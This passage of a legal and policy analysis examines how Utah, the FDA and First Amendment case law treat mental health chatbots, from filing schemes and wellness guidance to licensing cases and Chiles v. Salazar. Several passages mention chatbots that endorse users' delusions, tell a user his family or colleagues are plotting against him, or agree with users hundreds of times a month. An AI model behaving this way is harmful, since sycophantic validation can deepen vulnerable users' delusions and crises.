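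The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Mental Health Chatbot Policy Filing Form* (2026) requires a copy of the policy, a $400 fee and a signed statement that the product is a mental health chatbot and that the policy meets the statute's requirements. The statute does not require the division to assess the policy's quality. A company would learn whether its policy was good enough only if the state accused it of unlicensed practice and it had to prove its defence. It would then have to show that it had kept every promise in the policy, which gives its lawyers a reason to promise as little as the statute permits.

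The division has accepted filings since 7 May 2025. Its web page lists no filers, so it is unclear whether any company has used the scheme. The filings are generally public records, so a journalist or researcher could probably find out by asking.

Companies may have little reason to file. The defence covers charges of unlicensed practice, which states have rarely brought over chatbots. It does not apply when an injured user sues, which companies probably have more reason to fear. The filing could even help that user's lawyer, because it would be a signed list of the harms the company foresaw.

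### Utah's agreements with single companies

Utah also makes exceptions for individual products. Under a regulatory mitigation agreement, the AI office and the agency responsible for a rule relax that rule for one company, temporarily and under supervision. The state announced the office's first agreement in December 2024. It was with ElizaChat, a Utah company whose app lets schools offer teenagers conversations about relationships, emotions and personal goals. According to TechBuzz News (2024), which published the announcement, ElizaChat gets 30 days to correct the app if it strays into licensed therapy.

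*ElizaChat*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, describes a gradual introduction in participating school districts. Parents must consent, the app must alert a trusted adult if a student seems to be at high risk, and the company must report regularly on safety and outcomes. The office also states that the AI does not provide therapy, though ElizaChat would have little need for relief from the therapy laws if that were certain. The agreement is valuable because nobody can say in advance when a supportive conversation with an unhappy fifteen-year-old becomes treatment.

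The office has not posted any results on that page. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a pilot can run for 12 months, with up to two 12-month extensions. An agreement is not a state endorsement, and it does not affect the FDA's authority or a user's right to sue.

Utah has since used the same method for a much narrower task. The Utah Department of Commerce describes an agreement with Legion, a company whose AI may renew existing prescriptions for common psychiatric drugs, such as antidepressants, but not controlled substances. A doctor reviews each renewal at first, and the company can move to lighter checks only after meeting set benchmarks. This works because the state can count how often the AI and the doctors agree. In a conversation about loneliness, a kind reply may be the most harmful one, so mistakes over a month of such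 conversation would be much harder to count.

### How the FDA separates treatment from wellness

Federal law defines a medical device largely by its intended use, the purpose its maker gives it. Software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is generally a device. Since 2016, the definition has excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA explains this boundary in its guidance *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January to replace a 2019 version. The guidance is not binding, but it shows companies which claims the agency does not intend to regulate.

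The FDA treats stress management as general wellness, so a company could advertise that "our chatbot helps you manage stress". If it advertised the same program by saying "our chatbot helps treat your anxiety disorder", it would be describing a medical device.

A company may even use the word "anxiety". The FDA's examples of acceptable products include software that tracks sleep, work and exercise and, "as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety". The company has to claim that healthy habits help, and there must be general agreement that they do. It may not claim that the software treats the illness.

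The table applies both sets of rules to four illustrative claims, assuming that each chatbot holds long, therapy-like conversations. The less certain entries are inferences from the wording.

| What the company tells the public | FDA | Utah, HB 452 |
|---|---|---|
| "Helps you manage stress" | General wellness, if low risk | Covered if a reasonable person would expect help with a mental health condition |
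| "Teaches relaxation, which may help you live well with anxiety" | Probably general wellness, if low risk | Probably covered |
| "Helps treat your anxiety disorder" | Medical device | Covered |
| "Ask me anything" | Not a device on the strength of that claim | Unclear |

A wellness product must also be low risk, but the FDA clearly wrote its test with hardware in mind. A product fails if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses technology that could endanger people without specific controls, as lasers and radiation can. The examples of risky products include sunlamps and devices that stimulate the brain. The guidance never mentions chatbots, so it does not settle whether software that might endorse a user's delusion is low risk. The technology criterion is broad enough for the FDA to decide that such software is not.

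Another passage that could matter excludes products from the wellness category if their "functionality", and not just their advertising, includes treatment guidance. That would seem to exclude a stress-relief chatbot that started taking a user through a course of treatment for depression. But the passage comes in a discussion of products that measure things like blood pressure, and the FDA may not have meant it for chatbots. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy* (2026) describes the January guidance as part of a move to relax restrictions, which makes an aggressive interpretation less likely.

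### The November 2025 meeting

On 6 November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside advisers, met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the hypothetical product they considered, a therapy chatbot that a doctor could prescribe to an adult with major depression who was not in therapy. The hypothetical patient had repeatedly refused therapy but was willing to try software.

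The advisers saw benefits, including earlier treatment and better access in rural areas. They worried that the chatbot might make things up or miss signs that a human therapist would notice. They wanted a clinician to examine the patient first, partly because drug use or a physical illness can look like a psychiatric disorder, and to agree a plan in case the symptoms got worse. They also suggested a one-tap button for emergency help.

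Their standards for evidence were stricter than current practice. They doubted that a waiting list, which the Therabot trial used, was an ideal comparison. They also wanted trials to record harmful events and cases where the device missed a problem. They asked for the label to warn about overuse and state clearly that the product is not a human therapist.

The FDA then asked about less restricted versions of the product, ending with one available without a prescription that would diagnose and treat several conditions on its own. Its users might only feel sad and might never have seen a doctor. The advisers were more comfortable with using the product for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression. They mentioned self-harm and unhealthy attachment to the chatbot as risks, and wanted long, high-quality trials by independent investigators. For children, they also wanted a clear separation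 between wellness and medical care, so that products do not gradually shift from one to the other.

That last version is close to how many people already use general-purpose assistants. But the committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, opened the meeting by saying that it would not focus on widely available generative AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). So the advisers called for long trials of a hypothetical product while millions of people were using something similar that the FDA had not reviewed. Becker's Behavioral Health reported at the time, in *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use*, that most AI mental health tools on the market were outside FDA regulation.

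The committee only gives advice. The law firm Sidley described the FDA that month as "just beginning" to develop its rules for generative AI mental health devices (*U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices*, 2025). The January 2026 guidance did not take up the committee's suggestions. It is not clear that the FDA has authorised any generative AI chatbot to treat a mental illness.

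### What clearance cost Woebot

Woebot had tried the medical route. Its chatbot, which started on Facebook Messenger in 2017, led people through exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reports that in 2021 the company won a "breakthrough" designation from the FDA for a product to treat postpartum depression. The designation gives a developer faster and closer contact with FDA reviewers, but does not permit it to sell the product.

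The company closed its main app on 30 June 2025. *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Her explanation deserves some caution because she was describing her own company's closure and start-ups fail for many reasons, but it fits the incentives. A company that claims to treat depression must pay for trials and wait for a decision, while a competitor that offers companionship can launch immediately and improve its product every month.

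Safety concerns, as well as regulation, led developers to give up. Joe Braidwood, a co-founder of Yara AI, closed the company's chatbot later in 2025 because he had concluded that AI was "dangerous" for people in crisis, according to Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025). The company had trained the chatbot using the knowledge of mental health experts, the kind of work a purpose test would have encouraged, but Braidwood still did not think the result was safe enough.

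### Who chooses the purpose

The main weakness of a purpose test is that the maker usually chooses the purpose. If stating a medical purpose brings trials, filings and fees, many companies will state another one. Ash made a related complaint in a message to blocked users in Illinois, quoted by Fortune (2025), arguing that the ban had left "unregulated chatbots" free to cause harm. The argument serves Ash's interests, but it is largely right and also applies to the FDA's approach.

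Utah's reasonable-person wording makes relabelling harder, but the state's filing scheme gives companies a new reason to avoid the mental health chatbot label. A company that files a safety policy must certify that its product is a mental health chatbot and describe its purposes in a document that the public can probably obtain. If it writes that the chatbot helps people manage depression, it has given the FDA good evidence that the product is a medical device, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company not to file.

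General-purpose assistants are a different problem, because their makers do not have to hide anything. A conversation can move in one evening from a spreadsheet to a marriage to a conviction that the world is false, while the product's stated purpose stays the same. Even if Utah decided that HB 452 covers ChatGPT, OpenAI could comply with every compulsory duty while ChatGPT told a user that his family was plotting against him.

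The best argument for a purpose test is that it can let a good product reach people who get no treatment, including some who, like the FDA's hypothetical patient, refuse to see a therapist. Illinois would bar even a chatbot that had done well in a trial, as Therabot did. SB 903's exception for FDA-cleared chatbots was more sensible, if the agency clears any.

Mario Treto, who heads the Illinois department that enforces the state's ban, told Fortune that therapy requires empathy, clinical judgement and ethical responsibility that AI cannot yet truly replicate. He may be right, but that is a stronger reason to test these products carefully and keep clinicians involved than to deny a tested chatbot to someone who would otherwise get no care or use an untested chatbot that the law does not cover.

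## How older law treats advice columns, coaches and bloggers

Utah and the FDA ask what a product is for, but courts dealing with human advisers have more often asked whom the adviser was addressing. A state can usually require a licence from someone who advises a particular client, but it has much less power to require one from someone who publishes advice for everyone. Judges have applied this distinction to an investment newsletter, a parenting column, a campaign website and two people who gave advice about diet. None of these cases involved software, but they are the closest precedents for a service that gives personal advice without a licence.

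### The newsletter and the hotline

Christopher Lowe ran a firm registered as an investment adviser under a federal law of 1940. His criminal convictions included misappropriating a client's money and stealing from a bank. In 1981 the Securities and Exchange Commission revoked the firm's registration and barred him from working with any investment adviser. Lowe kept publishing newsletters that commented on the markets and recommended particular stocks to buy or sell. The main one had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers. The Commission sued to stop him.

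In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Lowe, a publisher of investment newsletters. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 exempted genuine publications "of general and regular circulation", and five justices read the exemption broadly. They concluded that Congress meant to regulate people who give "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns, whether by written or verbal communication". They thought publications sold openly to anyone did not pose the same risk of fraud and overreaching as personal dealings. Because the statute settled the case, the majority did not decide whether the First Amendment protected the newsletters.

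The newsletters had also advertised a telephone hotline, which looks much more like a chatbot than the newsletters do. The trial judge had barred Lowe from advising subscribers by telephone, by individual letter or in person, and Lowe did not challenge that part of the order in the Supreme Court. He could therefore publish his opinion of a stock, but could not tell a caller whether to sell it.

Three other justices agreed that Lowe should win but thought the 1940 law did cover him, so they had to consider the Constitution. Justice Byron White wrote for them that someone practises a profession when he "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand" and claims to exercise judgement for that client based on the client's needs and circumstances. In his view, a state that licenses such people restricts their speech only incidentally, but without this "personal nexus" between adviser and client,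 the state is regulating speech itself and has to meet the First Amendment's demands. Lower courts have relied on his test ever since, although it never had a majority.

### A columnist and a candidate

John Rosemond had written a newspaper column on parenting for nearly forty years, and more than 200 papers carried it. He had a master's degree in psychology and a North Carolina licence as a "psychological associate", but no licence in Kentucky. In February 2013 a Kentucky paper printed a column in which he called a teenager a "highly spoiled underachiever" and told the parents to take away the boy's electronics and suspend his privileges until his grades improved. The tagline described Rosemond as a "family psychologist". After a formerly licensed psychologist complained, the state's psychology board and attorney general asked Rosemond to sign an agreement to stop. Unlicensed practice could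 bring six months in jail, but Rosemond sued instead of signing.

In *Rosemond v. Markham* (2015), Kentucky's psychology board argued that a newspaper columnist had provided a psychological service by answering a particular parent's question. The board conceded that it would not have objected to general advice on raising children. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky treated that concession as proof that the board was restricting the column because of its content. The board therefore had to satisfy strict scrutiny, and it failed.

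The judge called the question-and-answer format "nothing more than a literary device". Rosemond usually did not know who had written to him, never followed up and took no money from the people he answered. Nobody knew whether the teenager's parents had read the reply. The board's chair knew of no one the column had harmed in its forty years, and the board had never investigated any other columnist or author for using the title.

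The ruling comes from a single trial judge and concerns only how Kentucky applied its law to Rosemond. The judge also wrote that the outcome "might be different" if Rosemond had claimed a Kentucky licence or entered into a relationship with a client there. Emilie, the Character.AI psychiatrist, did claim a licence in the investigator's state, so the ruling is of little help to the company on that point.

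Mary Louise Serafine won on broader grounds. She ran for the Texas Senate in 2010 and called herself an "Austin attorney and psychologist" on her campaign website. She had taught psychology at Yale and Vassar, but her doctorate did not qualify her for a Texas licence. The state's psychology board ordered her to drop the title and stop offering psychological services. In *Serafine v. Branaman* (2016), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ruled against the board on both orders.

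The judges accepted that states can restrict professional titles in advertising. But they wrote that Serafine was "seeking votes, not clients", so her website was political speech and Texas could not apply its title rule to it. Under this reasoning, rules like California's and Tennessee's are fairly likely to survive a legal challenge when they apply to a company's advertisements, which do seek customers.

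The court then considered Texas's definition of the practice of psychology. It concluded that the definition could cover life coaches, Weight Watchers staff and leaders of Alcoholics Anonymous groups, if they had taken some graduate-level classes and followed a code of ethics. It could even cover the author of a marriage-advice column. The board's chairman had testified that he could not say, without more information, whether the definition covered golf coaches or stop-smoking programmes. The court held the definition overbroad, meaning it prohibited a substantial amount of protected speech along with the speech that the state could regulate.

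In *Serafine*, Texas could not save its definition by promising to enforce it sensibly. The same objection applies to the Illinois ban on AI therapy, because yoga teachers have to rely on the regulator not to enforce it against them. On its face, the Illinois definition is broader than the Texas one, since it covers services to "improve" mental health and does not require any graduate training. Illinois is in a different federal circuit, so its courts do not have to follow *Serafine*, but a company challenging the ban would cite it.

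The Fifth Circuit left open the hardest question, whether the board could stop Serafine's one-to-one sessions on personal growth and relationships. Her lawyer did not ask the court to decide it, and the judges only assumed, for the sake of argument, that a state may regulate what a professional tells an individual client. The Texas Tribune (2016) reported that Texas afterwards planned to rewrite its definition.

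### A blogger who gave three kinds of advice

Steve Cooksey gave both public and private advice on his website, so his case could have settled where the line between them lies. Doctors diagnosed him with type 2 diabetes in 2009. He rejected the high-carbohydrate diet that dietitians recommended and ate a high-fat, low-carbohydrate "Paleolithic" diet instead. He said this diet let him stop taking insulin. His website had about 20,000 visitors in December 2011 and January 2012 and carried a disclaimer that he had no medical training.

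Cooksey answered selected questions in an advice column. He also gave free "mentoring" to visitors who posted questions or stories about their diets, and sold life coaching to people who wanted more help. One coaching package cost $197 a month for twenty 15-minute phone calls and eight emails.

In January 2012 Cooksey disagreed with a speaker at a diabetes seminar, and someone there reported him to North Carolina's dietetics board. The board's director told him to take down his coaching service. Its complaint committee then marked up pages from his website and crossed out the coaching packages. The committee allowed him to post a meal plan, but not to recommend it directly to people who wrote to him. It also objected to his answering diabetics' specific questions in public, because it considered this "assessing and counseling". *North Carolina Free Speech Oral Argument*, from the Institute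 for Justice, the law firm that represented him, describes the board's rule as also covering private emails and calls, whether or not anyone paid.

The board therefore required a license when Cooksey responded to facts a person had supplied. Under that rule, a chatbot could offer almost nothing without a license except a page of standard advice.

No appeals court decided whether the board was right about Cooksey's column, mentoring or coaching. A trial judge dismissed his lawsuit because the board had taken no formal action against him. In *Steve Cooksey v. Michelle Futrell* (2013), the Fourth Circuit reversed the dismissal and sent the case back. It held that he could sue because the telephone call, the red-pen comments and a letter reserving the right to keep monitoring him would deter an ordinary person from speaking. Under this ruling, an AI developer that blocks users in one state after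 a regulator's warning could probably challenge the warning without waiting for a fine.

Earlier in 2013 the same court had been less sympathetic to paid personal advice. A woman who wanted to work as a psychic and spiritual counsellor in Chesterfield County, Virginia, challenged the county's rules for fortune tellers. The court gave her work some constitutional protection because the county could not show that fortune-telling was inherently deceptive, according to Justia's *Moore-King v. County of Chesterfield, VA* (2013). But it upheld the rules, reasoning that governments may license and regulate people who serve clients for pay, as the Free Speech Center explains. Her work is closer than a dietitian's to what a companion chatbot does, since she offered general life guidance and claimed no medical knowledge.

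### The paid coach who lost

Heather Kokesch Del Castillo is the clearest example of a state stopping an unlicensed adviser. She started a health-coaching business in California, where she needed no licence, and moved it to Florida in 2015. She called herself a "holistic health coach". New clients filled in a health form, and she gave them individual advice about food, exercise and daily habits, mostly online. She never diagnosed anyone or contradicted a client's doctor, and she told clients with unusual symptoms, such as drastic weight loss, to see a doctor.

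A licensed dietitian reported her in 2017, and an investigator contacted her posing as a client. The Florida Department of Health fined her $500 for "providing individualized dietary advice in exchange for compensation" and charged her $254.09 for the investigation. She sued, arguing that her advice was speech and that Florida's licensing law had to meet strict scrutiny.

The Eleventh Circuit ruled against the diet coach in *Heather Kokesch Del Castillo v. Secretary, Florida Department of Health* (2022), holding that Florida was regulating professional conduct and that any effect on speech was incidental. The judges considered themselves bound by their court's earlier decision in *Locke v. Shore*, which had upheld Florida's licensing of commercial interior designers, and did not reason from the facts of diet coaching.

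*Locke* had rested on two grounds. One came from Justice White's opinion in *Lowe*, which some courts had developed into a doctrine that gave "professional speech" less protection. The Supreme Court refused to recognise that category in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about notices in crisis pregnancy centres, but confirmed that states may regulate professional conduct even when it involves speech. Because that was the other ground for *Locke*, the Eleventh Circuit concluded that *Locke* had survived and ruled against Del Castillo.

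The ruling is therefore weaker support for regulating chatbots than its result suggests. An interior designer produces drawings and specifications that other people build from, whereas Del Castillo only talked and wrote to her clients. The court did not have to explain why the two should count as the same kind of conduct. Supporters of licensing nonetheless welcomed the decision. The Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics' *An Update on Licensure in Florida* (2022) argues that such laws protect consumers from unqualified practitioners. Del Castillo asked the Supreme Court to take the case, which Florida opposed (WUSF, 2022), but the ruling stood. Its reasoning may not survive the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Chiles v. Salazar*, as *Occupational licensing has a First Amendment problem* (2026), an opinion piece by a CrossFit lobbyist, forcefully argues.

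While the case was under way, Florida changed its law, and the change is more useful for thinking about chatbots than the ruling. Since 2020, anyone has been able to sell nutrition advice as long as they do not use a dietitian's or nutritionist's title and the client is not under a doctor's direct care for a disease that requires nutritional treatment. Obesity does not count as such a disease. Both conditions are much easier to check than whether a conversation amounted to counselling.

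A similar rule for mental health would let a chatbot talk to anyone who was not in treatment for a disorder, as long as it claimed no professional title. A company could simply ask users at sign-up whether they were in treatment. But the rule would protect people who already have a clinician and leave out people with undiagnosed illnesses. Most of the Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis was apparently worsened by chatbots were in a first episode, and many of them could probably have truthfully answered no and been allowed to use the chatbot.

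The table sets out the facts of the five main cases.

| Case | Who received the advice or claim | Did they pay? | How the speaker described themselves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lowe* (1985) | Newsletter subscribers | Yes | Publisher, after losing his registration | Lowe won under the statute |
| *Cooksey* (2013) | Readers, website visitors and coaching clients | Only the coaching clients | Layman with no medical training | He could sue, but the court did not rule on the advice |
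| *Rosemond* (2015) | Newspaper readers | Not for answers | "Family psychologist" | Rosemond won |
| *Serafine* (2016) | Voters | No | "Psychologist" | Serafine won |
| *Del Castillo* (2022) | Individual clients | Yes | "Holistic health coach" | Florida won |

### Coaching as the nearest human parallel

Like many chatbots, life coaches listen to one person's problems, give advice suited to that person and return to the subject the next week. This is lawful, and most states do not license coaches. A coach may help a client plan a career change or recover from a divorce but may not treat the client for depression. The line between these activities is as vague for coaches as for chatbots, and states seldom test it. Serafine had offered one-to-one sessions for many years, and the Texas board did not complain until she ran for office.

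Utah has had a public dispute over therapists who lost their licences and continued to work as life coaches, and legislators there have since considered how to define what an unlicensed coach may not do. Revoking a licence is the strongest sanction a licensing board has. It stops a therapist from offering therapy, but it may not stop them from talking to the same clients about their marriages as a coach.

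*Lowe* is relevant here because Lowe, too, had lost permission to advise clients and found another way to sell his opinions. He won because he was publishing to everybody. A former therapist who takes on coaching clients is advising individuals, which the trial judge had barred Lowe from doing by telephone. The older cases therefore give Utah a better argument against such a coach than the Commission had against Lowe's newsletters.

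Regulators have had more success against coaches under consumer protection law. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission accused Lurn, a seller of online business coaching, of making unfounded claims about how much its customers could earn, and the company agreed to pay $2.5 million. In 2019 the Commission and Utah's Division of Consumer Protection sued Zurixx, which sold seminars and coaching on buying and reselling houses, over its promises about earnings. The regulators did not have to show in either case that coaching requires a licence, or decide whether the techniques the companies taught were any good.

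This approach also avoids most of the constitutional trouble. In his *Lowe* opinion, Justice White thought the government could not stop newsletter publishers from publishing, but he saw no serious First Amendment problem with making them disclose material facts to prevent fraud. Utah's consumer protection division, which also enforces the state's chatbot law, could sue a company that falsely promised that its chatbot relieves depression. But laws against deception do not reach a coach who makes no false promises and encourages a client's worst ideas, or a chatbot that does the same.

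A coach can serve far fewer people than a chatbot can. Cooksey's package promised each client five hours of telephone calls a month, so a coach who spent 160 hours a month on such calls could serve only 32 people. A coach also gets tired, has other commitments and may at some point tell a client to see a doctor. A chatbot can talk to millions of people, at any hour of the night. States may have been able to leave coaching alone partly because a single bad coach can harm only a few people.

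### Which side of the line a chatbot is on

On one reading of these cases, a chatbot gives personal advice. A user describes a quarrel with her sister, and the chatbot writes a reply about that quarrel which nobody else will see. Rosemond's defence that the question was a literary device would fail here, because the person who asked receives the answer, can act on it within minutes and can ask a follow-up. The Supreme Court's phrase about advice "attuned to a client's concerns" fits the exchange. North Carolina's dietetics board would easily have decided that the chatbot was assessing and counselling.

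The reasons courts have given for the distinction also support this conclusion. Lowe's newsletters circulated openly, so rival advisers and disappointed subscribers could criticise them. A psychologist complained about Rosemond's column after reading it in a newspaper. When a chatbot tells a man that his colleagues are plotting against him, usually nobody else sees the message. A columnist also cannot agree with the same reader several hundred times in a month, as chatbots did with some people in the logs Moore and colleagues studied.

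On the other reading, no professional is involved. Justice White's test requires someone who takes a client's affairs in hand and claims to exercise judgement on the client's behalf. OpenAI has not agreed to look after any particular user's marriage, and usually no employee knows the user is married. The company supplies the same system to everyone, and each user's own words determine the output. On this view, the company has published something like a very large self-help book that finds the right page for each reader.

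The comparison with a book is weak, because a book's author wrote every page before the reader opened it, and the reader's own account of events cannot change what is on it. Still, White's test is about what the adviser undertakes to do as well as how closely the advice fits the client. The four factors that recur in the cases therefore give different answers for different products:

- **Tailoring.** This mattered most in *Lowe* and was the basis of Del Castillo's fine. Nearly every chatbot that discusses a user's problems tailors its replies.
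- **A continuing relationship.** Rosemond won partly because he never followed up. A chatbot that remembers last week's conversation, or starts today's by asking about it, looks much more like a coach.
- **Payment.** Florida's law applied only to paid advice, but Lowe's subscribers paid too, and the Fifth Circuit held that payment does not turn advice into commercial speech. Many chatbot users pay nothing, and those who subscribe are mostly paying for access to a general tool.
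- **Claimed expertise.** Courts are most willing to let a state act against a false claim in a commercial setting. A therapy app and a character like Emilie claim expertise, whereas a general-purpose assistant usually does not.

An app that sells weekly support sessions for anxiety meets all four and would probably fall on the personal side, with Del Castillo's coaching. A general-purpose assistant clearly meets only the first, though a memory feature brings it closer to the second. A court could reasonably place it in either category, but its maker's weakest argument is that its advice is "general". A better argument is that the company has never undertaken to act as anyone's adviser.

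Even if a court decided that chatbots give personal advice, licensing would work differently for them than for people. A state that licenses dietitians tells someone like Del Castillo what she must study and which exam she must pass. White considered licensing rules lawful when they are rationally connected to an applicant's fitness to practise. No state offers a chatbot a way to qualify, so a licence requirement excludes good and dangerous chatbots alike. Illinois could answer that no software is yet fit to practise, but that is a factual claim, which a company might try to disprove with a clinical trial.

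The distinction between public and personal advice also doesn't separate good advice from bad. Kentucky's board told Rosemond that it had no objection to the quality of his services, and Florida fined Del Castillo although she sent clients with worrying symptoms to their doctors. Rosemond's column would have had the same protection if its advice had been terrible.

All five of these people were also defending their own right to speak. None of these courts had to consider whether a company has the same right when its model writes to a stranger and no employee has read the text.

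## What states may forbid after Chiles v. Salazar

Unlike Heather Del Castillo, who lost her case because she advised clients without a licence, Kaley Chiles was licensed. Colorado objected to what she wanted to say to some of her clients, and on 31 March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court sided with her by eight votes to one in *Chiles v. Salazar*. The opinions do not discuss chatbots, but they limit any law that makes a chatbot's lawfulness depend on what it says.

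### Why states described therapy as conduct

The First Amendment restrains laws about speech far more than laws about conduct. A city can ban outdoor fires and enforce the ban against a protester who burns a flag, because the ban applies whatever the fire's message. States therefore had good reason to describe talk therapy as a treatment that happens to use words. Several federal appeals courts agreed when they upheld bans on conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed in a 2020 case from Boca Raton, Florida, noting that teaching and protesting are activities too.

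The Supreme Court had considered a related argument in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), which concerned a California rule requiring certain crisis pregnancy centres to tell clients that the state paid for some abortions. California defended the rule as a regulation of "professional speech", a category the Court refused to recognise. The Court did accept that a state faces an easier test when it requires businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech, or when it regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally. Neither exception depends on whether the speaker has a licence. Colorado tried to defend its law under the second.

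### What the Court decided

Chiles has a master's degree in clinical mental health and treats clients only by talking to them. Some, including minors, are content with their sexuality and want help with their families or social lives. Others want to reduce same-sex attraction or feel more at ease with their bodies. A 2019 Colorado law barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, with penalties of a fine, probation or loss of the licence. It expressly allowed them to offer acceptance and support, and to assist someone going through a gender transition. Chiles challenged the law only as it applied to conversation, and did not object to its ban on physical techniques such as electric shocks.

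Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that Colorado was regulating speech, because speech was all that Chiles offered. He wrote that "the First Amendment is no word game", so calling a conversation a treatment does not turn it into conduct. Laws that depend on the content of speech generally have to pass strict scrutiny. Colorado had also favoured one viewpoint over another, which the Court considers more serious. Chiles could lawfully help a gay teenager who wanted to accept his sexuality, but not one who wanted to change it.

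The majority also narrowed the exception for conduct to speech closely tied to separately unlawful conduct, such as an offer to sell contraband, and to laws like the fire ban that have nothing to do with the message. Colorado's law fit neither category, and the state had conceded that life coaches and other unlicensed people could lawfully give the advice it forbade Chiles to give. A state that exempts coaches, clergy and friends from its counselling law could face the same difficulty if it calls a chatbot's identical advice unlawful conduct.

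Colorado's last argument was that states have always policed substandard care. Gorsuch answered that the first state bill to license counsellors apparently dated only from 1976, and that licensing laws traditionally set the qualifications for entering a profession without dictating a professional's point of view. Malpractice law differs, he wrote, because a patient must prove that the professional breached a duty and caused an injury. Those requirements leave more room for speech than a list of forbidden statements does. The distinction should help families who sue AI companies, since they too must prove an injury.

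The Court sent the case back without striking down the law and told the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

### The concurrence and the dissent

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result but wrote separately that laws restricting a subject without taking sides on it would raise "a different and more difficult question". She argued that the Court has often relaxed its scrutiny when there was no realistic danger of the government suppressing ideas it disliked, as in a 2024 trademark case. She thought many rules about what doctors and counsellors say to patients might well pose no such danger. Most AI therapy laws would have a better chance of surviving under her approach, because they forbid a chatbot to treat depression at all, whatever it recommends.

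Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, argued that a standard of care always favors some viewpoints, because its purpose is to require good treatment and forbid bad treatment. A state may stop a doctor from encouraging a patient's suicide, or a dietitian from telling someone with anorexia to eat less, and both rules depend on viewpoint. She feared that talk therapy might become "effectively unregulatable".

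The majority opinion does not directly resolve those two examples. A rule against encouraging a patient's suicide could probably pass strict scrutiny, since the state's interest is overwhelming and the rule is narrow. The anorexia rule is harder to justify, because the same sentence is good advice for many other patients. A chatbot's harmful agreement usually resembles the anorexia example, because the danger depends on the user.

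### How courts have used the ruling since

The most important later decision on licensing is *Brokamp v. District of Columbia* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Elizabeth Brokamp, a counsellor licensed in Virginia, wanted to see clients in Washington by video but turned them away because regulators told her she needed a District licence. On 24 June Judge Timothy Kelly held that the licence requirement violated the First Amendment as applied to her. He wrote that her practice consisted of talking to clients and "nothing more", as quoted in *Virginia Counselor Wins Lawsuit Challenging District of Columbia's Restrictions on Teletherapy Sessions* (2026) by the Institute for Justice, which represented her.

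*Brokamp* goes beyond *Chiles*, because the District had not told Brokamp which views to express. It had only required a licence, the kind of rule that Gorsuch described as traditional. But the judge's order protects only one counsellor, who has more than twenty years' experience and a licence from neighbouring Virginia. Wake Forest University, which trains counsellors, reads the decision as leaving licensing in place and notes that the District offered no evidence of harm. A chatbot company has no such licence, and a state defending an AI law could offer the chat logs and experiments on sycophancy as evidence of harm.

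Brokamp had lost a nearly identical case against New York. The Second Circuit upheld that state's licence requirement in 2023, calling the law "narrowly tailored by statutory definition and exemptions" in a passage quoted by JD Supra. New York's long list of people who may give advice without a licence helped to save the statute by confining it to something closer to treatment. Exemptions can therefore strengthen a state's defence as well as weaken it. However, the court applied a test that is easier to meet than strict scrutiny, and its reasoning looks weaker since *Chiles*.

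The Center for Individual Rights' *Federal Court Halts Enforcement of Louisiana's Ban on People Saying "Psychological"* (2026) describes a third case, in which Judge deGravelles ruled for counsellors who are not licensed psychologists but wanted to use the word "psychological". He rejected Louisiana's argument that they were inherently misleading the public. Citing *Chiles*, he also rejected the state's claim that its ban on practising psychology without a licence covered only conduct. The centre represented the counsellors, so its account is partisan, but the ruling suggests that states risk losing in court if they restrict a profession's vocabulary as well as its titles.

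The Supreme Court has not been quick to extend *Chiles*. On 20 April it declined to hear two cases in which lower courts had upheld licensing rules for drone mapping in North Carolina and property mapping in California, according to Suderman (2026). The same day it left in place a Fifth Circuit decision protecting a Texas veterinarian's online advice about pets, according to the Institute for Justice's *Victory! Texas Veterinarian's First Amendment Rights Prevail* (2026). Declining a case is not a ruling on the merits, so these orders don't show how the Court would rule.

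Commentators disagree about how much of licensing is at risk. The National Association of Social Workers (NASW) is concerned about how courts will now treat state standards of care. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* calls the decision the first use of the First Amendment to subject a state's power to protect children from harmful therapy to strict scrutiny. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) expects effects well beyond conversion therapy. But Gorsuch called the question before the Court "a narrow one", and Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin (2026), in *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope*, think courts may confine the decision to its facts.

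The narrow reading seems right for rules about training, exams and fraud. It is less convincing for a rule that forbids a conversation because of its subject, since *Brokamp* shows that at least one judge is willing to strike down such a rule without finding that the state favored one viewpoint.

Companies have already used *Chiles* against technology laws. Graves and colleagues describe a suit filed in April in which Elon Musk's xAI argued that a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems was forcing it to change editorial decisions about its model. Colorado repealed the disputed provisions the next month, which may end the case without a ruling. RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, argues that under *Chiles* a law about "advice" restricts speech because of its content. New York replied that the advice is part of an unlawful conspiracy over prices. The court had not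 ruled by mid-July.

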